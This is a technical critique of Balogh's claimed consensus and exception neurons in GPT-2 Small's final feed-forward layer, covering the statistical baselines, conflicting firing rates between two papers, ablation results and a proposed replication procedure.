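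The last two columns follow from Balogh's counts of how often each neuron was active together with neuron 2123.

Choosing neurons this way guarantees some opposition between them. If one neuron is more active on tokens with high scores and another on tokens with low scores, they will seldom be active together, even if nothing else connects them. Researchers need to test whether the opposition is stronger or more orderly than the selection alone would produce.

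### The gradient

The consensus count is the number of consensus neurons active on a token, from 0 to 7. As it rises, the exception neuron becomes less active and the layer writes a shorter vector.

| Consensus count | Share of tokens | Exception neuron active | Average length of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
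| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

The exception neuron's firing rate falls at every step, including in all 10,000 of Balogh's random resamples of the data, so chance variation is not a plausible explanation. The change in output length is less surprising because Balogh chose the neurons by the length of the residual, which is part of the output.

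Balogh calls the pattern "two regimes" and compares it to software with a fast path and a slow path. The averages fit this description only roughly, because output length must also vary with the count when the exception neuron's state stays the same. If length depended only on that state, values of about 69 when the neuron is inactive and 201 when it is active would reproduce the first and last rows of the table. But the average at a count of 1, where the neuron is active on 83.6% of tokens, would then be about 179, whereas the actual average is 155.5.

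The steep part at the top of the gradient also covers few tokens. Only 19% of the tokens that activate the exception neuron activate none of the seven consensus neurons, and 22% activate four or more. On average, 2.1 consensus neurons are active when the exception neuron is active, and 5.6 when it is not.

### What "mutually exclusive" means here

Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each consensus neuron and calls this "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". The percentage comes from the formula

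exclusivity = 1 − (tokens with both neurons active) / (tokens with at least one active)

Neurons 2123 and 2 were active together on 18,259 tokens, and at least one of them was active on 429,427. Their exclusivity is therefore 1 − 18,259/429,427, or 95.7%.

Most of that figure follows from how often each neuron is active. Neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 on 78.3%. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.8% of tokens, and at least one on 11.3 + 78.3 − 8.8 = 80.8%. Their exclusivity would then be 1 − 8.8/80.8, or 89%. Even if neuron 2 were active on every token that activates neuron 2123, their exclusivity would be 1 − 11.3/78.3, or 86%. The possible values for this pair therefore range only from 86% to 100%.

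The four possible combinations are easier to interpret:

| | Observed | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Only neuron 2 active | 74.6% | 69.5% |
| Only neuron 2123 active | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| Both active | 3.7% | 8.8% |
| Neither active | 14.1% | 19.2% |

Neurons 2 and 2123 tend not to be active together. This happens less than half as often as it would for unrelated neurons, which is a strong association. In a strict either-or relationship, exactly one of them would be active on every token, but this is the case for 82% of tokens, compared with 72% by chance. Neuron 2 is active on 32% of the tokens that activate neuron 2123, and when neuron 2 is inactive, neuron 2123 is also inactive 65% of the time. The correlation between their on-off states is −0.40.

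### Controls

Balogh compared the eight neurons with 1,000 random sets. Each random set had seven neurons active on more than half of all tokens and one active on 1% to 10%.

| Measure | The eight neurons | Random sets that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the rare neuron's firing rate from count 0 to count 7 | 94 percentage points | 0 of 1,000 |
| Output length at count 0 divided by length at count 7 | 2.77 | 10 of 1,000 |
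| Average exclusivity | 95.8% | 220 of 1,000 |

Balogh accepts that high exclusivity partly results from firing rates. A neuron that fired on 4% of tokens, independently of the consensus neurons, would score about 96%.

The gradient is much harder to dismiss, since the best random set reached only 53.5 points. However, the random sets had the same firing rates as the eight neurons but weren't chosen by a similar search. A search through 3,072 neurons could probably find a set with a fairly steep gradient for many properties of tokens. A stricter control would repeat Balogh's search with a different property, such as how common each token is, and compare the gradients.

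The gradient also held at all five thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0, with a decrease at every step, although the total decrease shrank from 96 to 23 percentage points. At 1.0 the average consensus neuron is active on only 23% of tokens, so many ordinary tokens have low counts. Exclusivity rose from 94.1% to 99.3% over the same range, but it would also have risen, from about 87% to 95%, for unrelated neurons with the same average firing rates.

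Finally, Balogh repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 Small with random weights. At every count, neuron 2123 was active on about 78% of tokens and the layer's output had the same length. Training therefore produced the pattern, but this test is easy to pass, because any learned structure would be missing from an untrained model. The random model also had an average exclusivity of 81.7%, which is further evidence that the measure means little without a baseline.

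### The 27 named neurons

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh adds 19 neurons to the original eight. Balogh sorts the 20 neurons outside the consensus group into three tiers by how often each is active on tokens where neuron 2123's output exceeds 1.0.

| Group | Neurons | Active on exception tokens | Share of output length | Role according to Balogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including 2123 | 90–100% | 54% | Reset the prediction towards words such as "the" and "in" |
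| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | 23% | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | 4% | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries |
| Consensus | 7 | not given | not given | Each monitor one aspect of normal language |

Balogh writes the scheme as a short program. If the exception neuron fires, the three tiers act. Otherwise, at least five consensus neurons are active, and the prediction is better left unchanged. Even as a summary of which neurons are active together, the program omits the 16% of tokens in the March data that have an inactive exception neuron and fewer than five active consensus neurons.

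The evidence for the core is the high Jaccard similarity between its neurons. For each pair, this is the number of tokens with both neurons active divided by the number with at least one active, which equals one minus the exclusivity. Every pair of core neurons scores at least 0.91 and the closest pair scores 0.998, so Balogh calls the five a "fused mega-neuron".

As with exclusivity, the result depends on firing rates. Balogh points out that two unrelated neurons would have a similarity of about 0.90 if each were active on 95% of tokens. At 99.9%, their similarity would be 0.998. Balogh gives the core's firing rates only for tokens on which neuron 2123 is active. On those tokens, neuron 2123's similarity to any other neuron equals that neuron's firing rate. To show that the core neurons form a unit, one would also need their firing rates on other tokens.

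### How the tiers behave outside exception tokens

An appendix to *Darkness Visible* gives some of this information as enrichment, which Balogh defines as a neuron's firing rate on exception tokens divided by its rate on all tokens.

| Neuron | Group | All tokens | Exception tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2123 | Core | 70.9% | 100% | 1.41 |
| 584 | Differentiator | 6.2% | 8.3% | 1.33 |
| 2378 | Differentiator | 5.7% | 7.4% | 1.30 |
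| 737 | Specialist | 4.0% | 4.9% | 1.22 |
| 1602 | Differentiator | 22.7% | 24.4% | 1.08 |
| 611 | Differentiator | 67.2% | 71.8% | 1.07 |
| 20 others | Various | not given | not given | 0.96–1.01 |

Most of the named neurons are therefore about as active on exception tokens as on other tokens. The 20 include at least three of the other four core neurons (the appendix covers only 26 of the 27 neurons).

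Part of the reason is that the appendix defines exception tokens differently from the tiers, as all tokens on which the absolute value of neuron 2123's output exceeds 0.1. These make up 70.9% of the text, so no neuron can have a ratio above 1.41 (1/0.709), and the ratios understate any real connection. A more informative comparison is between tokens on which neuron 2123 is active and those on which it is not. Neuron 584 is active on 8.3% of the first group and only about 1% of the second, a clear association. For the large group of neurons with ratios between 0.98 and 1.01, the two rates differ by less than a tenth.

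The different definitions can also explain why neuron 584 has a rate of 8.3% here but belongs to a tier with rates of 35% or more. If it were active on 35% of the strongest exception tokens and 3% of the weaker ones, its overall rate would be about 8%. The core is harder to reconcile with the appendix. Neurons that are active on at least 90% of the strongest exception tokens, but no more active on exception tokens in general than on other tokens, are probably active on nearly all tokens. Their high Jaccard scores would then be weak evidence of a link to exceptions.

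Neurons 584 and 2378 are the best evidence for a unit larger than one neuron. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.889, while unrelated neurons with the same firing rates would score at most about 0.33. For the tiers as a whole, a table of every neuron's firing rate on tokens above and below the 1.0 threshold would be useful.

The scheme also seems to depend on knowing which neurons to look at. Balogh's survey of all 12 layers includes an automatic search of layer 11, which found an exception neuron with about the expected firing rate (10.9%). But the highest Jaccard similarity was 0.123, so the search did not recover the core.

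### Two incompatible sets of firing rates

The two papers give different rates for neuron 2123 itself.

| Neuron 2123 counts as active if | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| its output is above 0.1 | 11.3% | not given |
| the absolute value of its output is above 0.1 | not given | 70.9% |
| its output is above 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |

The absolute value could account for the gap between 11.3% and 70.9%. GELU outputs are below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, and only the April rule counts these outputs as active. If the neuron's input were in that range on 60% of tokens, both figures could be right.

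The rest of the April description rules this out. Balogh reports two peaks in the neuron's activations, the larger near 0.3. Negative GELU outputs never reach that magnitude, so this peak must consist of positive outputs. In March, however, Balogh found outputs above 0.01 on only 13.1% of tokens, too few to form a large peak at 0.3.

The rates above 1.0 also disagree, even though taking the absolute value makes no difference there. With samples this large, the difference between 6.2% and 11.3% is unlikely to be due to chance. The papers may have used different passages or prepared the text differently. The April paper may also have kept the 11.3% figure from March but attached it to a different threshold. Balogh lists a code repository for each paper, and the model and text are public, so a histogram of the neuron's outputs would settle the question.

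The new rule also changes the consensus count. The average firing rate of the seven neurons rises from 75% to about 85%, and the share of tokens with a count of 7 rises from 26% to 38%. The share with a count of 0 falls from 2.3% in March to 0.1% in April, or 206 of the 204,800 tokens in one April experiment.

This may explain why the two papers contradict each other about which tokens have low counts, though neither paper tests it. In the March paper, Balogh describes the tokens with a count of 0 as function words such as "a", "the" and "to". In the April paper, paragraph breaks and rare word fragments make up 27% of the tokens with a count of 0, while function words and punctuation dominate at a count of 7. If the consensus neurons have slightly negative outputs on words like "the", the March rule would count those neurons as inactive and the April rule would count them as active, which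 would move those words from the bottom of the scale to the top.

The April paper also gives a different account of how Balogh chose the consensus neurons. They must be active on more than 75% of tokens, be strongly selective for some kinds of token, and write in roughly the same direction as the layer's average output at high counts. The March selection used none of these criteria. Neurons 2361, 1831 and 2600 would fail the first, because they were active on 72%, 69% and 57% of tokens in the March counts.

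### Changing labels

Balogh labels the neurons by looking at the tokens on which they are most active. Some labels changed between March and April.

| Neuron | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | General punctuation | Clausal continuation ("and", "but", "also") |
| 2361 | Subordinate clauses | Syntactic elaboration ("that", "while") |
| 2460 | Content words | Relational embedding ("an", "into", "per") |
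| 2600 | Default-on | Concrete reference (dates, names, currency signs) |

The March and April papers give compatible labels for neuron 2361, but not for others. The April paper describes neuron 2 as inactive at clause boundaries, where much punctuation occurs. The April examples for neuron 2460 are function words, not content words. The March paper also associates neuron 2600 with subject pronouns such as "he" and "she". Balogh warned in March that the labels were after-the-fact descriptions that nobody had independently validated.

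Labels of this kind suit rarely active neurons better than frequently active ones. Under the April rule, neuron 2928 is active on 91% of tokens, so a list of tokens that activate it could include most English words. The tokens that leave such a neuron inactive are more informative. Balogh reports, for example, that neuron 2600 is active on only 1.8% of occurrences of "natural" and 3.1% of occurrences of "social".

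The exception neuron's label is uncertain as well. In April, Balogh wrote that it detects tokens where the model "doesn't yet know what's happening". To test whether this includes confusing grammar, Balogh wrote 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". Readers of the second version may at first think the dog scratched the vet. The neuron's average activation was almost the same in both versions (0.102 and 0.105), so it does not seem to respond to this kind of difficulty.

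Balogh also reports that the model's surprisal at the critical word was higher for sentences with verbs like "scratched" in 10 of the 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits. But the values listed for the individual pairs show higher surprisal in only 8 pairs, with a median difference of 0.3 bits.

### Earlier names for the same neurons

Stolfo and colleagues had already included at least four of the 27 neurons (2123, 2910, 584 and 2378) among their six entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence through the final normalisation. Balogh places 2123 and 2910 in the core, and 584 and 2378 among the differentiators.

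The older label is a reason to doubt that the core resets the prediction towards function words. Ranking the vocabulary by an entropy neuron's value puts some words first, but the scores differ little because the unembedding barely responds to what the neuron writes. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) had found something similar in GPT-2 Medium. Each of the model's last six layers has at least one neuron that is among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons have very long values, and in each layer at least one of them ranks function words highest. But the scores in these rankings are unusually close together, and Katz and Belinkov conclude that the neurons, which they call regularization neurons, do not change the final probabilities dramatically.

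A long output in these directions would also explain why the core contributes over half of the output length on exception tokens but hardly affects perplexity. Balogh attributes this to a constant offset that the rest of the stream overwrites. Stolfo and colleagues' account has more direct evidence for neurons 2123 and 2910. They measured how much of each last-layer neuron's effect passes through normalisation, and the share was substantial for these two.

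Stolfo and colleagues' experiments with repeated passages do not fully fit two of Balogh's other descriptions. Neuron 2123 is active on the easily predicted second copy, and disabling the strongest induction head substantially lowers its activation, so the neuron does not respond only when the model lacks information. Balogh also treats neurons 584 and 2378 as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. But when Stolfo and colleagues capped neuron 584 on repeated text, the model became slightly less confident, the opposite of what happened with neuron 2378. The two neurons may be active on the same tokens and still have opposite effects.

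Neuron roles can also change with further training. Baroni and colleagues found that 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning considerably weakened the effect of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They think their training settings probably caused this. A program of named neurons may therefore apply only to one set of weights.

The exception neuron writes in much the same direction as the average of the consensus neurons, which is a further problem for the idea of two separate paths. Balogh found a cosine similarity of 0.838 between the exception neuron's value and the average consensus value, and comments that both paths push towards the same safe vocabulary. If the exception neuron (2123) writes mostly in directions that the unembedding barely responds to, the consensus average largely does too. When the exception neuron takes over from the consensus neurons, the source of this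 part of the output changes much more than its direction.

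## What the consensus count predicts, and in which models

The last layer of GPT-2 Small outputs longer vectors on tokens with low consensus counts, but a long vector can have little effect on the prediction. In March, Balogh measured the effect directly by zeroing the layer's whole output and comparing perplexity with and without it at each consensus count.

### Removing the whole layer

| Consensus count | Perplexity with the layer | Perplexity without it | Increase | Share of the layer's total benefit |
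|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 26% |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 16% |
| All tokens | 32.3 | 37.7 | 16.9% | |

The count is for the current token, while the perplexity is for the prediction of the next one. The last column comes from multiplying the number of tokens at each count by the rise in their average log loss. These products add up exactly to the total rise in log loss because no later layer moves information between positions, so removing the output at one token doesn't change any other prediction.

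Removing the layer does less harm with each increase in the count. Balogh describes the difference between the lowest and highest counts as more than fourfold, and in log loss it is 3.7-fold (0.36 against 0.10). So on average, the count predicts how much the next prediction depends on the layer. But low counts are rare, and tokens with a count of 5 or more account for about 61% of the layer's total benefit.

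The experiment doesn't show why the count predicts how much removing the feed-forward output worsens the model's predictions. Balogh chose the neurons in a way that ties the count to the length of the output vector, and removing a longer vector will usually change the prediction more. Comparing tokens with different counts but equally long output vectors would show whether the count predicts anything that length doesn't.

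Zeroing the layer's output removes its linear part as well as its nonlinear part, but the routing model is about which tokens need the nonlinear part. A closer test would replace the layer with its best affine approximation and measure the loss at each consensus count. Balogh made this replacement in GPT-2 Medium but did not sort the tokens by consensus count. Of the 23 layers tested, replacing the last one hurt performance the most.

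Group averages also don't show how well the count works for individual tokens. In the GPT-2 Medium study, thirteen features, including word frequency, part of speech and position, together explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how much a token needed the nonlinearity. Even the classifier given the whole input vector did only somewhat better than guessing. Running the same tests on the consensus count would show whether it predicts any better.

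### Removing the named neurons

Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus count, and forcing it on for high-count tokens had no measurable effect. The neuron therefore indicates the layer's state without controlling it. Balogh compares it to a display of a vote's result, which can be removed without changing the result.

The neuron may still affect individual tokens, because perplexity is an average and improvements on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss instead, and found an effect for neuron 2123.

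In April, Balogh zeroed the larger groups of named neurons on 204,800 tokens.

| Neurons removed | Number | Perplexity | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.79 | | |
| Core | 5 | 31.86 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 32.20 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% |
| Specialists | 5 | 31.69 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All three groups | 20 | 32.44 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

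The separate changes add up to only 1.2%, compared with 2.1% when the groups are ablated together, so the groups partly compensate for one another. In log loss, the combined change is still only about an eighth of the 16.9% change for the whole layer, though the two experiments used somewhat different samples. Most of the layer's benefit must come from the seven consensus neurons, which Balogh did not ablate as a group, and the roughly 3,045 unnamed neurons.

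The small figure for the core averages two opposite effects. Removing the core raised perplexity by 2.4% at low counts and lowered it by 0.4% at high counts. Balogh calls this a Simpson's paradox, but that would require a trend that holds within each group to reverse when the groups are combined. The split is some of the better evidence for the routing program, because it shows that the core neurons help on low-count tokens and slightly hurt on high-count ones.

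The specialists' negative result may come more from the test text than from the neurons. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, and the Wikipedia collection formats its headings and paragraph breaks differently, so neurons that detect boundaries could help prediction on ordinary web text but hurt it here.

None of these ablations has a control that ablates other neurons. Ablating ten random neurons would probably have less effect than ablating the differentiators, but ablating ten with equally large outputs might not. Replacing activations with their averages would also be more informative than zeroing them, because it preserves any constant contribution.

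### Does the layer do harm at high counts?

Balogh argues in both papers that the layer is counterproductive when most consensus neurons are active. The evidence is how the layer changes the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word. For the March paper, the table shows the ratio of the probability with the layer to the probability without it. For the April paper, it shows the average difference between the two.

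| Consensus count | March: with the layer ÷ without | April: with the layer − without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | +0.187 |
| 1 | 1.08 | +0.094 |
| 2 | 1.05 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 1.03 | +0.030 |
| 4 | 0.97 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.004 |
| 6 | 0.90 | −0.014 |
| 7 | 0.85 | −0.020 |

In the April data, the layer starts to lower the correct word's probability between counts of 4 and 5. Balogh writes that this matches the March analysis, but in that analysis the change comes between 3 and 4. However, the layer lowers perplexity at every count, including 7.

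The correct word can become less likely on average while perplexity improves. Suppose there are only two tokens to predict:

| | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct word, first token | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the correct word, second token | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average probability | 0.41 | 0.455 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 10.5 |

For two tokens, perplexity is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the probabilities, so with the layer it is 1/√(0.80 × 0.02) = 7.9. The layer lowers the correct word's probability by 0.10 on the first token and raises it by only 0.01 on the second, so the average probability falls. Log loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities with and without the layer, so it rises by only 0.12 on the first token and falls by 0.69 on the second, where the probability doubles.

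Perplexity is the better guide here, both because GPT-2's training minimised log loss and because average probability rewards overconfidence. If "tea" is the next word 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, a model that gives those probabilities scores an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives "tea" a probability of 1 scores 0.60, even though it gives "coffee" a probability of 0.

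A drop in the correct word's average probability does not show that the layer is harmful. The layer lowers that probability by 0.010 across all tokens, when the April figures are weighted by the number of tokens at each count. Yet removing the layer raises perplexity by 16.9%.

Balogh's own figures on top-ranked words also favour the layer. Among the 77,950 April tokens with a count of 7, where the layer was supposed to do the most harm, it moved the correct word into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. That is a net gain in accuracy of 5.3 percentage points.

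### The case for skipping the layer

Balogh proposes skipping the layer for tokens with a count of 7 to save computation, and leaves measuring how much this would raise perplexity to future work. One practical advantage is that a program would need to compute only the seven consensus neurons before deciding whether to compute the other 3,065.

The March ablation shows that, under that paper's firing rule, skipping the layer on the 26% of tokens with a count of 7 would raise overall perplexity by about 2.5%. It would save about 2% of the model's feed-forward computation, because it affects one layer of twelve on a quarter of the tokens. Skipping the layer at counts of 5 and above, where the April paper describes it as counterproductive, would raise perplexity by about 10%. The April rule gives more tokens a count of 7, so the increases would differ somewhat under that rule, but nothing in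 either paper suggests that skipping the layer would lower perplexity.

Replacing the layer with an affine function might work better than removing it. In GPT-2 Medium, a gate that chose between a layer and its affine approximation could often save computation with very little loss in performance. Someone could use the public model and text to test whether the consensus count would make a good gate.

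### Lower confidence as an explanation

The layer might lower the average probability by making the model less confident. Lower confidence reduces the correct word's probability when the model's first choice is right, and usually raises it when the first choice is wrong. The two-token example and entropy neuron 2378, one of Balogh's differentiators, both show this pattern.

Attention heads near the end of GPT-2 Small can have similar effects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in layer 10 that reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that attention heads in layer 11 suppressed the correct answer when GPT-2 Small had to name a product's developer. A component that lowers the probability of a correct word may therefore still be useful.

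For the consensus count, however, lower confidence is only a possible explanation, because neither of Balogh's papers reports how the layer changes the entropy of the prediction at each count. Lower confidence also can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform change in confidence doesn't change the ranking of words. At a count of 7, the layer changed whether the top-ranked word was correct on 14% of tokens (11,204).

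One test would be to remove the layer and divide all the word scores by a constant, chosen at each count to minimise the loss. If this recovered most of the 10.1% at a count of 7, the layer would mainly be adjusting confidence there. A second test could use the version of GPT-2 Small that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without normalisation, in which entropy neurons should have almost no effect. If the layer still lowered the correct word's average probability at high counts, entropy neurons could not be the main cause.

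### Two different groups of tokens at count 0

The most striking figures in both papers come from tokens with a consensus count of 0, but these tokens differ between the papers. They make up 2.3% of the text in the March paper and 0.1% in the April paper.

The predictions differ as well. In April, the model's top-ranked word had an average probability of 0.057 at count 0 before the feed-forward layer acted. The correct word's average can't have been higher, so perplexity without the layer must have been at least 1/0.057, or about 17.5, compared with 7.7 in March. The layer's effect was also much larger in April. Adding 0.187 to an average of at most 0.057 makes the correct word more than four times as likely, compared with 1.15 times in March.

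The 43.3% rise in perplexity and the 0.187 gain in probability therefore measure different effects. The April result comes from only 206 tokens. Its confidence interval, from 0.145 to 0.231, is well above zero, so the layer clearly helps on those tokens, but they are too few to matter much for the model's overall performance.

The papers agree more closely at a count of 7, where both find that the layer makes the correct word slightly less likely on average.

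### Other layers of GPT-2 Small

Balogh surveyed all twelve layers in both papers, but the conclusions differ. In the March paper, Balogh reported related structure in layer 0 and in layers 7 to 11. In the April paper, Balogh wrote that the structure "crystallizes only at the terminal layer", meaning layer 11.

| Layers | Exception neuron (March) | Consensus neurons (March) | Highest Jaccard similarity (April) |
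|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0.06–0.16 for layers 0 to 3 |
| 1–3 | no | 0 | as above |
| 4–6 | no | 0 | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 0.26–0.36 for layers 7 to 9 |
| 8 | yes | 3 | as above |
| 9 | yes | 0 | as above |
| 10 | yes | 3 | 0.384 |
| 11 | yes | 7 | 0.123 by automatic search, 0.998 for the known core |

The surveys disagree partly because they looked for different relationships between neurons. In March, Balogh searched for neurons that tend to be inactive when an exception neuron is active. The April survey used Jaccard similarity to search for neurons that are active at the same time as an exception neuron.

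The April comparison doesn't support the claim about layer 11. The 0.998 figure comes from neurons Balogh already knew about. The automatic search, the only method available for the other layers, gave layer 11 a lower similarity than every layer from 4 to 10. A search that misses the known core in layer 11 could also miss similar groups elsewhere. The comparison would also need to correct for firing rates.

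The March survey also has gaps. Balogh reports that the exception neuron's firing rate falls steadily with the consensus count in every layer from 7 to 11, but lists no consensus neurons to count in layer 9. The text also says layer 10 has no clear group of consensus neurons, while the table lists three. Layers 7 to 11 have 1, 3, 0, 3 and 7 consensus neurons respectively, which is compatible with a pattern that develops with depth, although the increase is far from smooth.

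It seems safe to conclude only that some opposition between rarely and frequently active neurons exists in several late layers, and that the example in layer 11 is the clearest anyone has described. The search methods used so far can't establish that this example is unique.

### GPT-2 Medium and Large

Balogh reports that the pattern does not carry over cleanly to GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) or GPT-2 Large (36 layers). But the tests on these larger models reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 Small for the exception neuron (2123) and the seven consensus neurons.

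A neuron's number has no meaning outside its own model. Shuffling the neurons in a layer doesn't change the layer's output, as long as each neuron keeps its key, bias and value. Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium is therefore no more related to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small than any other neuron is. Balogh acknowledges in an appendix that these are different neurons and leaves a proper search to future work.

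The results look like what one would expect from an arbitrary choice. In GPT-2 Medium, 58% of tokens had a count of 0 and hardly any had a count above 3, so the seven "consensus" neurons were not frequently active. Neuron 2123 was active on about 2% of tokens regardless of the count. Balogh ran this test on layer 11, in the middle of GPT-2 Medium, whose last layer is layer 23.

For GPT-2 Large, the appendix gives results for layer 35, the last, although the main text refers to layer 11. Balogh sees a mild version of the pattern there, but in the opposite direction. In GPT-2 Small, neuron activity and the length of the layer's output both fall as the count rises. In GPT-2 Large, both rise, with neuron 2123 active on 1.6% of tokens at a count of 0 and 10.1% at a count of 3.

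These checks therefore provide no evidence about whether larger models have consensus and exception neurons. Balogh nevertheless uses them in March when discussing what the report calls the capacity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a layer with only 3,072 neurons has too little room for smoother solutions and has to rely on sharp switching, while the 4,096 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Medium and the 5,120 in GPT-2 Large make switching unnecessary. Balogh considers this the most important alternative explanation and finds the larger models consistent with it. But nobody searched those models for the pattern, so its apparent absence doesn't support the hypothesis.

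The hypothesis is still worth testing. Balogh suggests training narrower versions of GPT-2, where the pattern should be stronger, and pruning larger models to see whether it returns. Comparing the existing GPT-2 models is less decisive, because they also differ in depth and residual stream width, and all have four neurons per stream coordinate.

In the April paper, Balogh argues that the pattern appears in layer 11 because that layer is the last chance to adjust the model's output. If so, GPT-2 Medium and Large should also have the pattern in their last layers, 23 and 35. The capacity hypothesis instead predicts that it will be weak or missing there. A proper search of those layers would favour one prediction or the other.

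### What a fair replication would involve

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Research on entropy neurons shows how to do one, because several groups have searched new models for those neurons by their properties rather than their index numbers. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model the size of GPT-2 Small and found a new pair of neurons with opposite effects on entropy. Baroni and colleagues identified neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 as the strongest in GPT-2 Medium. Tighidet and colleagues selected entropy neurons separately in each model and compared the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating each of 100 random sets of the same size. The effect was at about the 99th percentile in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only the 91st in Mistral-7B and between the 92nd and 93rd in Pythia-1.4B.

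For consensus neurons, a replication could proceed as follows:

1. Recount the original eight neurons in GPT-2 Small under both firing rules, on the same tokens. This would resolve the conflicts between the two papers before anyone tries to extend the result.
2. Fix the search procedure in advance, including the threshold and the number of neurons, and run it from scratch in every layer of each new model.
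3. Choose the neurons on one set of texts and measure the gradient on another, including text that isn't from Wikipedia.
4. Repeat the search with an unrelated property, such as token frequency, as a control.
5. Measure the loss at each count with the layer removed and with an affine replacement, comparing tokens whose outputs are equally long.

The third step matters because Balogh found that a similar pattern disappeared on new text. The tokens in GPT-2 Medium that seemed to need the nonlinear layer were no more consistent in passages of fiction than in other Wikipedia articles. The correlation between their average needs in the original text and in the fiction was −0.06. Of the 100 listed tokens that appeared often enough in the fiction, only 22 still qualified. The consensus count may generalize better because it depends on context as well as the token, but both of Balogh's papers on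 GPT-2 Small use only Wikipedia text.

A good first test would be the five GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, which differ only in their random starting weights. If each had its own group of consensus neurons opposed to an exception neuron, even with different index numbers, the pattern would be a regular result of training. If only one or two did, it would be peculiar to those models, even if it is real in GPT-2 Small.

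Recent models with gated neurons would need a different definition of firing. Counting large activations of either sign as "active" would group together tokens where the neuron adds its value and tokens where it subtracts it, so a replication would have to treat these as separate states.
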